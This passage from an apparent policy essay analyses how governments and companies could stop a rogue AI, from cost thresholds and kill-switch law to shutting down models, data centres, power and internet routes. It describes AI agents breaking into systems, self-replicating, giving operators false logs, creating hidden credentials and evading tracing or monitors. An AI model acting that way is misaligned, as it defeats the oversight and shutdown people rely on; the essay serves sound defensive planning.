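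Vermeer's test for the nuclear option is that the attack must do more harm to the AI's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to keep fighting it. The same test would be sensible for any drastic measure. If the AI had backups and shielded robots, while people lost their computers, telephones and power, a nuclear attack would leave people worse off even if it destroyed most copies of the AI.

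### When a measure is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens damage on roughly the scale that the measures would cause. This would be right if the threat were certain and the measures worked perfectly. A more realistic rule needs four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of the measure to society, including deaths and injuries.
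- *L* is the loss if the threat is real and nobody takes the measure.
- *e* is the share of that loss the measure would avert.
- *p* is the probability that the threat is real.

The measure averts an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worth taking when this exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a rogue AI threatens to cause a $5 trillion loss. Shutting down several cloud regions for a few days would cost $50 billion and avert a fifth of the loss, or $1 trillion, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 5%. A long national blackout would cost $4 trillion and avert half the loss, or $2.5 trillion, so it would not be worthwhile even if the threat were certain to be real. Even then, the loss would have to exceed $8 trillion to justify the blackout.

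| Loss if the threat is real | Threshold for the $50 billion shutdown | Threshold for the $4 trillion blackout |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 25% | Never worthwhile |
| $5 trillion | 5% | Never worthwhile |
| $16 trillion | 1.6% | 50% |
| $80 trillion | 0.3% | 10% |
| $550 trillion | 0.05% | 1.5% |

The last row uses human extinction, the top of Stix and colleagues' scale. If officials believe extinction is possible, a 1.5% probability is enough to justify a national blackout. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely, and two honest analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten. The calculation is therefore more useful for ruling measures out than for authorising them.

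A drastic measure has to be better than the milder alternative, not just better than doing nothing. The blackout averts an extra 30% of the loss compared with the cloud shutdown but costs an extra $3.95 trillion, so it is the better choice only when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is above about $13.2 trillion. If the expected loss is between $8 trillion and $13.2 trillion, the blackout is better than doing nothing but worse than the cloud shutdown.

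These quantities differ across Gruetzemacher's four cases. A more capable AI increases *L*. Entrenchment usually reduces *e*, because more copies survive, and increases *C*, because officials have to switch off things that people need. Extreme measures are therefore most tempting, and least likely to work, against the entrenched power-seeker.

Estimates of *p* would have to come partly from warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology lists several, such as agents manipulating their operators, concealing errors or acquiring permissions nobody gave them. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, the institute grades its warnings from 0 to 5. Officials would still have to judge how often such signs precede a real emergency, because a warning level isn't a probability.

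### False alarms and the cost of waiting

If a government shut down the cloud regions every time the probability reached exactly 5%, 19 of every 20 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Together, the 20 would cost $1 trillion, as much as the one justified shutdown would save. A government seems unlikely to survive even three such mistakes, so officials would probably demand much stronger evidence than the calculation requires. Companies would also comply more slowly after each false alarm.

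The danger is greater for automatic systems, because nobody checks the evidence before they act. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, except possibly if the AI had already damaged people's ability to respond. One idea in the paper is that infrastructure operators might shut down by default if they could not reach anyone in charge. This seems hazardous, because operators at a power station might be unable to tell an ordinary communications failure from one caused by a rogue AI.

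The opposite error is to miss a real threat, and a capable AI would try to make that error more likely. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that an AI could feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realizes anything is wrong. They set out a six-rung ladder of shutdown measures and say the milder ones might fail if, for example, people are slow to agree that control has been lost. A low estimate of *p* is therefore less reassuring when the AI could have tampered with the evidence behind it.

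Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the measure will still work afterwards. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the threat is real in the $5 trillion case. Shutting down the cloud regions immediately would avert an expected $200 billion of losses and cost $50 billion, for an expected net benefit of $150 billion. They could instead investigate for a week and shut the regions down only if the threat proved real.

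- If the measure stayed just as effective, waiting would be worth $190 billion, because officials would avoid the cost in the four cases out of five where the alarm was false.
- If the AI spread enough in that week to halve the measure's effectiveness, waiting would be worth only $90 billion.

Waiting a week is better here if the shutdown would still be at least four fifths as effective afterwards. This assumes the investigation reaches the right answer within that week, which is optimistic given that OpenAI took about nine days to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face break-in.

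The case for waiting is stronger for the blackout, because a false alarm would waste $4 trillion. With the same 20% probability and an $80 trillion loss, waiting a week is better even if the delay makes the blackout up to two fifths less effective. This supports taking cheap, reversible steps while investigators are still working, and holding back the most destructive ones for longer.

### Who should decide

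Gruetzemacher wants harsher steps to require higher authority. At Class 0 the natural decision-makers are developers, cloud companies and data-centre owners, who can act within minutes on their own property. However, they have too little incentive to shut systems down. A company that bears the whole cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the harm from a real threat would wait until the threat was ten times as likely as it needs to be to justify a shutdown for society. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised that testing could continue after the June alert, they may have been weighing a cost to the company against a danger mostly to others.

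In the United States, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), so officials would have milder choices than turning everything off. The Department of Homeland Security could order firms to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). That definition would include many incidents that Stix and colleagues call deviations, so the response would depend heavily on how the department judged the danger. In late November, Lieu was still trying to pass the bill in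 the last weeks of the congressional session (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

An order can also have wider effects than officials intend. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order was not a response to a rogue AI, but it suggests that officials may underestimate *C* when a company cannot easily comply without going further than the order requires.

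Measures affecting several companies or a national network would need approval from a minister or the head of an agency, and Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for the highest political authority. In *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) suggest safeguards for an emergency power to halt computing operations during an extinction-level threat. Congress would define the triggers in advance, and an independent body would have to authorise each use quickly. Courts and Congress would review each use afterwards, and the order would expire automatically.

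It is sensible to settle the triggers beforehand, because legislators can argue about false alarms more calmly before an emergency than during one. But Wasinger and Yang also want "extraordinary evidentiary standards", which are hard to combine with a decision within hours. Such standards also conflict with the calculation, in which the probability needed for action is lowest when extinction is at stake. The better argument for a high standard is that governments may abuse the power or badly misjudge the probability.

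This still leaves open who should decide when a response would harm people in other countries. A US president considering a worldwide internet shutdown would answer to American voters, but much of the harm would fall on people elsewhere. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could manage a widely distributed AI without either getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty, and leaves the question of international authority to future work.

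## Shutting down models, data centres and their electricity

If officials know which machines are running a rogue AI, they can try to stop those machines and leave most others alone. In an October 2026 report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues arrange the available measures on a six-rung ladder. Disconnecting a site from the electricity grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly measure.

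| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Likely speed | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | Seconds to weeks | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud company | Minutes | The AI has accounts and keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Minutes | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
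| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | Minutes if the operator agrees, days if a court has to order it | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchange points, data-centre operator | Hours to days | One missed connection is enough for the AI, and the legal powers are weak or untested |
| 6 | Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Minutes to carry out, but perhaps weeks to authorise | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

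The speeds are rough estimates and not part of the original ladder, which covers only the United States. Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately capable AI that runs somewhere identifiable and that its developer can't shut down. Officials would probably still want to obey the law in that case, and the law gives them few options. If civilisation were in danger, they might disregard the legal obstacles.

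The rungs can also fail together. A capable AI might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or break into the systems that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard several simultaneous failures as something a hostile AI would try to cause, rather than as an unlikely coincidence.

### What developers can do

The developer controls most of the first three rungs, which are by far the fastest. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitoring AI reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before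 the agents breached Hugging Face. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The new rule's most useful change is probably that uncertainty leads to a pause by default. After the June alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advised carrying on. Thirty minutes is also about the right length, but it leaves little margin, because each copy in Palisade's four-country chain took about 54 minutes.

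Anthropic has concentrated on finding out whether monitoring can catch sabotage in the first place. It says that the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 caught 50% of malicious behaviour. According to Axios, Anthropic tested the monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, caught 12 in some trials but not in others, and never caught the remaining 20. The 50% therefore seems to count every attack caught at least once. A real attack happens only once, and in a single trial the monitoring must have caught between 23% and 47% of attacks on average.

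Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so clumsier misbehaviour may be easier to catch. But METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched only some of them.

Revoking credentials is quick when somebody has a list of them. MuleSoft, owned by the software firm Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This should work well for a business whose own agent has gone wrong, but less well against an agent that has stolen or created credentials elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already obtained keys and accounts their operators didn't know about.

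Shutting down the model is the most thorough of the three measures as long as all the copies are on the developer's servers. Anthropic did this to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June export-control order. Without an order, a company might hesitate. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off data centres that earn them money. It says companies repeatedly saw models planning to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each incident. The book was written by campaigners against building superhuman AI, who have a motive to judge these decisions harshly, but companies do face commercial pressure to keep their data centres running.

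All of these systems protect only computers or accounts that somebody has connected to them, so they can't reach a copy on a hacked server or an open-weight model on other people's machines. The developer of an open-weight model can remove the file from the internet, but this doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed making AI chips that work only with a valid licence. An authority could then stop a chip by withholding its licence, whoever controlled the machine. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the think tank wants them hardened against tampering and that countries would have to agree to put them in every advanced chip. The millions of chips already installed without this mechanism would keep working.

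### An agent at a leased data centre

Colgan and colleagues give an example in which the first three rungs fail. A mid-sized firm licenses one of the strongest commercial models to run privately, trains it further for commercial hacking work and turns it into an agent. The agent runs at a colocation data centre, which rents space, power and cooling to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.

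- Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs, which show nothing wrong.
- Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created more of them under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list.
- Model shutdown fails because the developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

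The licence is the least typical part of the example, since developers usually keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. But a firm could create the same problem with an open-weight model and no licence. The example is otherwise a fairly easy case for the authorities, because the agent stays at one address and a known company owns or leases its hardware.

The data centre's operator could still turn off the firm's machines, and can normally cut the power to one customer's racks without affecting other customers. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of the supply to a 100-megawatt site. Persuading the operator to act would be difficult, because colocation operators don't usually know what their customers' machines are doing. The firm, relying on inaccurate logs, might also insist that nothing was wrong and threaten to sue.

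If companies don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown. But a judge would need evidence, and because the firm's records would be false, investigators would have to build the case from what the victims had noticed. American judges can grant temporary orders within a day when the danger is obvious, but connecting a few hundred puzzling break-ins with one customer at one data centre would take much longer.

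Officials might instead try to make network companies cut the site off. A large colocation data centre may have links to dozens of networks, each owned by a different company, and the agent needs only one of them. If there are ten connections and officials have an independent 95% chance of blocking each one in time, they have only about a 60% chance of blocking all ten. The data centre's operator could disconnect the firm far more easily by unplugging its cables inside the building, but an operator willing to do that would probably also be willing to turn off the servers. Officials would therefore mainly need the network companies when the operator won't cooperate, and a complete disconnection is hardest in that case.

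### Finding the machines

In the example, everyone knows or can find out where the agent is. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an AI as one reason a power shutdown might fail. The sites that could run a rogue AI are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracing a rogue AI through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. In a simple case the tracing would go roughly like this:

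1. A victim's logs show the address from which the attack came.
2. Public registers show which company holds that address.
3. If it is a cloud company, its own records show which customer was using the address at the time, and on which physical server.

If everyone cooperated, this might take a few hours. An AI could make it much slower by sending its traffic through a series of other hacked machines, because the victim's logs would then contain only the address of the last one. Investigators would have to start again at each machine, with a new owner and perhaps in a new country. They might also find only the harness, which can run on a cheap server while the weights sit on an expensive one elsewhere.

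Barnett and colleagues also mention watermarks (hidden patterns that a developer can build into a model's text) and software that detects AI writing. These could show that a message came from a particular model but not, by themselves, where the model was running. An AI that controlled its own software might also be able to turn the watermark off.

A register of AI chips would narrow the search for a rogue AI. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that governments could already track chip shipments through manufacturers and inspect data centres regularly. They considered chips that report their own location far from ready. Even a perfect register would show officials only where a rogue AI could be running. They would still need the cloud companies to work out which chips were running it.

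Consumer devices would be much harder to shut down than data centres. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down an AI confined to data centres "relatively technically straightforward", but they aren't sure anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. A data centre has an operator, staff and a master switch. The owner of a hacked home computer probably doesn't know that anything is wrong. A utility would have to cut off the whole household to cut power to the computer, and a laptop would keep running on its battery.

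Whether a model could hide this way depends on its size. A common form of compression, which stores each weight in half a byte at some loss of quality, would shrink Palisade's 27-billion-weight model from 54 gigabytes to 13.5, small enough for a good gaming graphics card. The strongest commercial models are probably far too large to fit on one even when compressed. For now, the AIs most likely to end up on home computers are the less capable ones, though the models that fit on a gaming card improve every year.

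### Backup power

A utility cuts off a data centre by opening a switch on the line that supplies it, but this doesn't disconnect the site's own batteries and generators. The batteries take over within a fraction of a second and power the computers for a few minutes while the generators start, so the computers can keep running without interruption.

Data centres in northern Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world, have shown this on a large scale three times in just over two years. None of these events was deliberate:

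- On 10 July 2024, a series of faults on the grid caused data centres to switch about 1,500 megawatts to backup power. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* counts 60 data centres and reports that they stayed off the grid for hours.
- On 17 February 2025, about 40 data centres switched over when a high-voltage line malfunctioned. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, compare their consumption to that of more than a million homes.
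- On 22 July 2026, another line fault moved about 3,800 megawatts to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer that PJM, the region's grid operator, has experienced.

In the 2024 case, the data centres' own controls, rather than utility equipment, disconnected them from the grid, as the American Public Power Association points out. The *Incident Review* by NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North American grids, found that the sites had switched to backup power because of the disturbance. Their equipment would presumably react in much the same way if a government ordered the utility to disconnect them.

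Data centres commonly store enough diesel to run their backup generators for a day or more and can arrange deliveries, so after cutting grid power, officials would have to wait for the fuel to run out or block the tankers. They could order the operator to turn the generators off, but an operator willing to comply could turn off the servers instead. Cutting grid power works best at sites where the AI chips have no backup supply, and officials would need to know in advance which sites those are.

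Cutting off many sites at once would also disturb the grid. Power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment, so voltage and frequency rise when a lot of demand disappears. In July 2026, according to PJM and the local utility, the first data centres to disconnect had been using 2,970 megawatts, and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, cites a sensor company's estimate that the grid took about 10 minutes to stabilise fully. People in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and odd noises from their refrigerators.

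The damage was slight for an unexpected loss of about 3% of the demand on PJM's grid, and PJM said that reliability had not suffered. In a planned disconnection, operators could reduce generation at the same time. The effect on the grid is therefore a reason to disconnect a large cluster in stages, but only a weak reason to spare a single site. PJM is now considering rules that would make data centres stay connected through brief disturbances (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Such rules would make accidental disconnections rarer but wouldn't stop backup power from taking over after a deliberate one.

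### Uncertain legal authority

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off a rogue AI's electricity fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal. Grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

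The US government sometimes tells data centres to leave the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators so that households would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). PJM also received approval to curtail data centres and other large users "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). An emergency order in October let a power distributor direct large customers to use backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

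These orders show that officials can act within days when electricity is short. But they are meant to save electricity by moving data centres to backup power, which would leave a rogue AI running. It is also doubtful whether officials could use them without a shortage.

Colgan and colleagues say current policy proposals deal mostly with who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act is a partial exception, though according to DW, companies would comply by disabling or throttling technical processes, not with a physical switch. The Act would strengthen the third rung of the ladder but do little about an agent that its developer can't reach.

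### When a targeted shutdown works

A targeted shutdown can end the emergency only if officials and companies find the machines, get permission and turn them off before the AI copies itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

If a court order took two days, an agent replicating at Palisade's pace of 54 minutes per copy could make more than 50 copies in that time, even if each copy made only one more. Real targets have better defences than Palisade's, so the true number might be much smaller, or zero. But if the agent can replicate at all, a delay of days is clearly dangerous, while a 30-minute pause rule might be quick enough.

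Larger models take longer to copy to another site. Sending 54 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about seven minutes. Sending a one-terabyte model would take more than two hours, and it would need a much larger machine to run on. Data centres often have faster connections, but an operator can limit how quickly data leaves the servers that hold the weights. The strongest models may therefore be easier to contain at first than smaller ones, provided somebody is watching the traffic.

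Cooperative companies also shouldn't escalate gradually, because losing a few credentials warns an agent while leaving it others it can use to leave. It would be safer to cut the network connection before revoking the credentials, or at the same moment, and then turn off the servers once investigators have copied the evidence from their memory. Officials can meanwhile seek a court order in case one of the companies stops cooperating.

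Shutdown is the best option when the AI is in a few known data centres and the operators are willing to help. It harms few other people, and the operators can turn everything back on within hours if the alarm proves false. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that control over energy matters most where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible sites. In Gruetzemacher's terms, these conditions fit a nuisance rogue or an AI that has only just escaped, but not a swarm on hacked servers or home computers, or any model with public weights, which somebody can restart the next day.

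Even after the AI has spread, shutting down the known copies might give defenders more time. Suppose it has 1,000 copies and a coordinated shutdown stops 99% of them. If the remaining ten double in number every week, there will be 1,000 again in a little under seven weeks. Defenders could use those weeks to fix the flaws that the copies had exploited.

A participant in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* describes a worse result in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The players unplugged all the servers internationally, but took a few months to secure everything. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and most players agreed that it would probably regain power. They were judging an imaginary superintelligence, and a weaker AI might never have recovered. The months of delay are easier to believe, since the players had to shut down machines in many countries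 and not just one leased data centre.

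## Cutting network connections

If officials can't find or switch off every machine running a rogue AI, they could cut the connections between the machines instead. This would hinder the AI's spread, because a copy needs a network to break into a new machine and send its weights there. It would also hinder coordination, because copies in different places couldn't share what they had learned or plan an attack together.

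Disconnection doesn't remove any copies of the AI. A copy on a server in Warsaw keeps running after the server goes offline, and if it already controls a local factory or pumping station, it can keep doing damage there. Gruetzemacher expects the threat to return at nearly its old strength once connections are restored, unless people have dealt with the copies by then. Disconnection therefore mainly gives people time to act, but they would have to do so without the internet.

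A partial disconnection could be enough. Suppose each copy would normally produce *R* new ones before somebody shuts it down. The population shrinks if officials block more than 1 − 1/*R* of the attempts to spread, which is half when *R* is 2 and 90% when *R* is 10. This assumes that people keep finding and shutting down copies as fast as before. They would probably be slower, because cloud companies manage their machines over the same networks. Copies would then survive longer and make more attempts to spread.

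Slow connections would also hinder an AI's spread far more than coordination among its copies. At 10 megabits per second, the 54-gigabyte model that Palisade tested would take 12 hours to send, and a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days. But a thousand text messages of four kilobytes each would take only about three seconds. Cutting only the fastest links might therefore keep large models from spreading but leave existing copies able to coordinate.

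### How traffic finds its way

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which belong to phone companies, cloud companies, universities and other organisations. Suppose a doctor in Lyon opens the website of a laboratory in Chicago:

1. The doctor's computer looks up the website's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get a numerical address. It asks a server called a resolver, which often has the answer stored. If not, the resolver starts with the root servers at the top of the system, which direct it to the servers for endings such as .com, and works down from there.
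2. The computer sends its request to that address. Networks on the way know where to pass it because their neighbours have announced which addresses they can reach. They make these announcements using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).
3. The request crosses from one network to another where the two meet, often at an internet exchange point, a building where many networks connect. It probably crosses the Atlantic through a submarine cable.

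Officials could interfere with the internet's domain names, traffic routes or physical connections. Vermeer examines all three options, assuming that the United States would have to act quickly and alone.

### Withdrawing routes

The most important networks for routing belong to the Tier 1 providers, the companies that run the internet's backbone. They exchange traffic with one another for free and can reach every other network. Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their route announcements at once.

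The US government would have to gain control of almost all of these companies at once. Nobody publishes an official list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. The providers would also have to quickly stop routing traffic once ordered to, but monitoring systems might treat the route withdrawals as a fault and automatically reverse them. The cutoff would also work only if the AI could not build its own fast routes through smaller networks and private links.

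Vermeer is most doubtful about the last of these assumptions, because a highly capable AI might easily set up new routes through systems it controlled. For a swarm of less capable agents, rerouting seems less of a worry than the politics. The US government can pressure American companies, but it has no quick way to make a Swedish or Japanese backbone provider disconnect its own customers.

In theory, secure routing could reduce the number of organisations that have to cooperate. The certificates that networks use to prove a route announcement is genuine depend on five regional registries, so officials might try to cut networks off through them. But this would work only if other networks checked the certificates and rejected routes without them. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey in which only 15% of respondents had even reviewed or tested BGPsec, which checks the whole path of an announcement.

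A simpler scheme, which checks only whether a network is entitled to announce an address, has spread much further. More than half of the address blocks in the global routing system now have a signed record. But signing records is easier than checking routes against them. According to the root server operators' *IETF126 Vienna Public Agenda* (2026), at least eight of the 13 root services had signed records for both types of internet address, but none reported validating other networks' routes. Networks generally accept a route that has no record, so cancelling records would disconnect very little.

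Accidents give some idea of what happens when a single provider fails. On 30 August 2020, the American backbone provider CenturyLink suffered a routing failure that lasted about five hours. Some customers tried to move their traffic elsewhere, but CenturyLink's network kept announcing their old routes. Vermeer uses this case to show how providers could prolong a deliberate outage. The case also gives reason to doubt that shutting down a few providers would be enough, because Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, recorded a drop of only about 3.5% in worldwide traffic.

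A small country with one main provider is much more exposed. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) describes a 12-hour disruption in February 2026 at Flow, Grenada's main provider. For about three and a half of those hours, all of Flow's traffic and its announced IPv4 addresses disappeared. Cloudflare suspects a routing problem, but Flow never gave a cause.

### Turning off names

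The United States has more influence over DNS. IANA's official list, *Root Name Servers*, shows 13 root servers, which are run by 12 organisations. Vermeer counts nine of these organisations as having headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. For this reason, he thinks DNS may be the easier target.

However, each of the 13 is a service that many machines provide from different places. Make Tech Easier (2026) reports 2,003 working instances on 11 August 2026, slightly more than the nearly 2,000 given in Vermeer's paper. The operators would have to turn off or change all of them, including those in countries that objected.

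Domain names would also keep working for a while, because resolvers store the answers to earlier lookups. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. It may take a little longer, since resolvers can keep the root's records for up to two days and some network administrators have their own copy of the root file. An AI that can copy itself in an hour would have plenty of time to spread before the shutdown took full effect.

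Germany had a smaller failure of this kind on 5 May 2026. DENIC, which runs the .de domain, replaced a set of cryptographic keys, and faulty software produced invalid signatures for most of its records (DENIC, *Final Report*, 2026). Resolvers that check signatures had to reject the answers. For about three hours, many people couldn't reach .de websites, including sites that didn't use signatures.

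Resolver operators reduced the effect without waiting for DENIC. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes the response of Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver. Failures rose over three hours as stored answers expired, though the resolver kept giving out many expired answers. Cloudflare then stopped checking signatures for .de and told other operators in a shared chat room, and several did the same. These operators were helping to fix an accident. They might obey a genuine emergency order, but a government would have to persuade them, in many countries, not to work around a deliberate failure.

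A more basic problem is that software doesn't need domain names. An agent that has broken into a server already has its numerical address and can keep thousands of addresses in a small file. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". Few people know even one numerical address, so turning DNS off would probably hurt people well before it hurt a capable AI.

The same applies to outages at companies that deliver websites. Hicks (2025), in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, traces a widespread failure to a single configuration change. Visitors couldn't open many well-known sites, but the underlying network routes still worked, so two hacked servers could still have exchanged data directly.

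### Unplugging exchange points and cables

Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around, but there is too much to unplug. Vermeer cites a count of more than 1,500 internet exchange points from the Internet Society, a nonprofit. He also cites PeeringDB, a database maintained by the networks themselves, which lists more than 1,000 with at least two connected networks. Submarine cables carry over 99% of the data that travels between continents, and more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between governments. Vermeer thinks it is physically impossible in the time available.

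A partial shutdown of the internet is more plausible than a complete one. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He also cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of all traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. That figure is ten years old and hard to verify, but there is little doubt that traffic is concentrated.

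Unplugging the public exchange points might cut off households and small businesses while leaving some of the AI's best connections intact. The largest technology companies own private links, fibre networks and even submarine cables that bypass these exchanges and connect the big cloud data centres, where a rogue AI could find the most chips. The few companies that own most of these private networks could restrict them much faster than any government could unplug the exchanges.

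The effect of losing a single cable depends on how many others a country has. In January 2026, traffic from the Republic of Congo fell to 82% below normal after damage to one cable, according to Cloudflare, and recovery took more than two days. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that a cable cut near Saint Lucia in June reduced the island's traffic by about 60% for most of a day. Losing one cable would have little effect on a country with dozens.

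### National shutdowns

Governments already disconnect their own populations fairly often. In September 2026 the phone company Vodafone published a report citing at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, the most on record. The following cases from 2026 are among the most complete:

| Country | Start | Near-total loss of traffic | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 13 January | About four days, with full service from 26 January | Effectively nothing; traffic at the domestic exchange point fell from 72 to 1 gigabit per second |
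| Republic of Congo | 15 March | About 60 hours | Almost nothing |
| Iran | 8 January | Nearly three weeks | Almost nothing, apart from two brief restorations |
| Iran | 28 February | 88 days | Well under 1% of earlier traffic |

These shutdowns were possible because a government has legal power over the phone and internet companies it licenses, and in many countries a few companies serve almost everyone. Uganda's regulator instructed the mobile operators to suspend public access. Governments can also schedule short shutdowns. Ohlsen describes ten in Sudan in April, each lasting about three and a half hours, to stop cheating in national exams.

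Iran's method was more selective than any of the three that Vermeer studied. Its networks kept announcing most of their addresses, so Cloudflare (2026) concludes that Iran probably filtered the traffic instead of withdrawing the routes. Approved users, some with special "white SIM cards", could still reach approved sites. Iran has also spent years building a domestic network to keep banks and government services running when foreign connections are down.

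A leak of less than 1% of normal traffic may be enough for a great deal of coordination. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity in Iran was at about 20% of its normal level when the second shutdown began and above 75% by the end. The data can't show who made the transactions or whether ordinary households could reach their money. A Bitcoin transaction is only a few hundred bytes, so Bitcoin activity can recover while total traffic remains close to zero. Messages between copies of an AI could get through in the same way.

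These shutdowns are also weaker evidence about stopping a rogue AI than the traffic figures suggest, because the governments wanted to silence the public. They exempted the ministries, banks and companies they needed, which own many of the servers that would be useful to a rogue AI. A copy of the AI on an exempted server would have stayed online. National shutdowns show that a determined government can disconnect most of its people within hours, but nobody has tested one against software that was trying to evade it.

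### Isolating one country or sector

A government might instead cut its country's international links and leave the domestic internet running. Vermeer mentions that the United States might isolate itself if it could make all its Tier 1 providers withdraw their routes. This would be most useful if nearly all the copies of the AI were abroad. If a thousand were already in the country, they could keep copying themselves between American data centres, which contain a large share of the world's AI chips.

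The United States would find it harder than Uganda or Iran to cut itself off from the global internet, because it has many more cables, networks and land connections. Many foreign hospitals and businesses run their software in American data centres and would lose access to it. American investigators would lose contact with many of the foreign companies whose records they needed.

Isolating a sector is cheaper and doesn't require finding the AI first. A water company could disconnect its pumps and treatment equipment from the internet and send staff to operate them by hand. This protects people from some of the worst attacks if the AI isn't already in the company's systems and enough staff know how to run the equipment manually. Officials would also need to know which systems to disconnect first, and the players in RAND's exercise had no such list.

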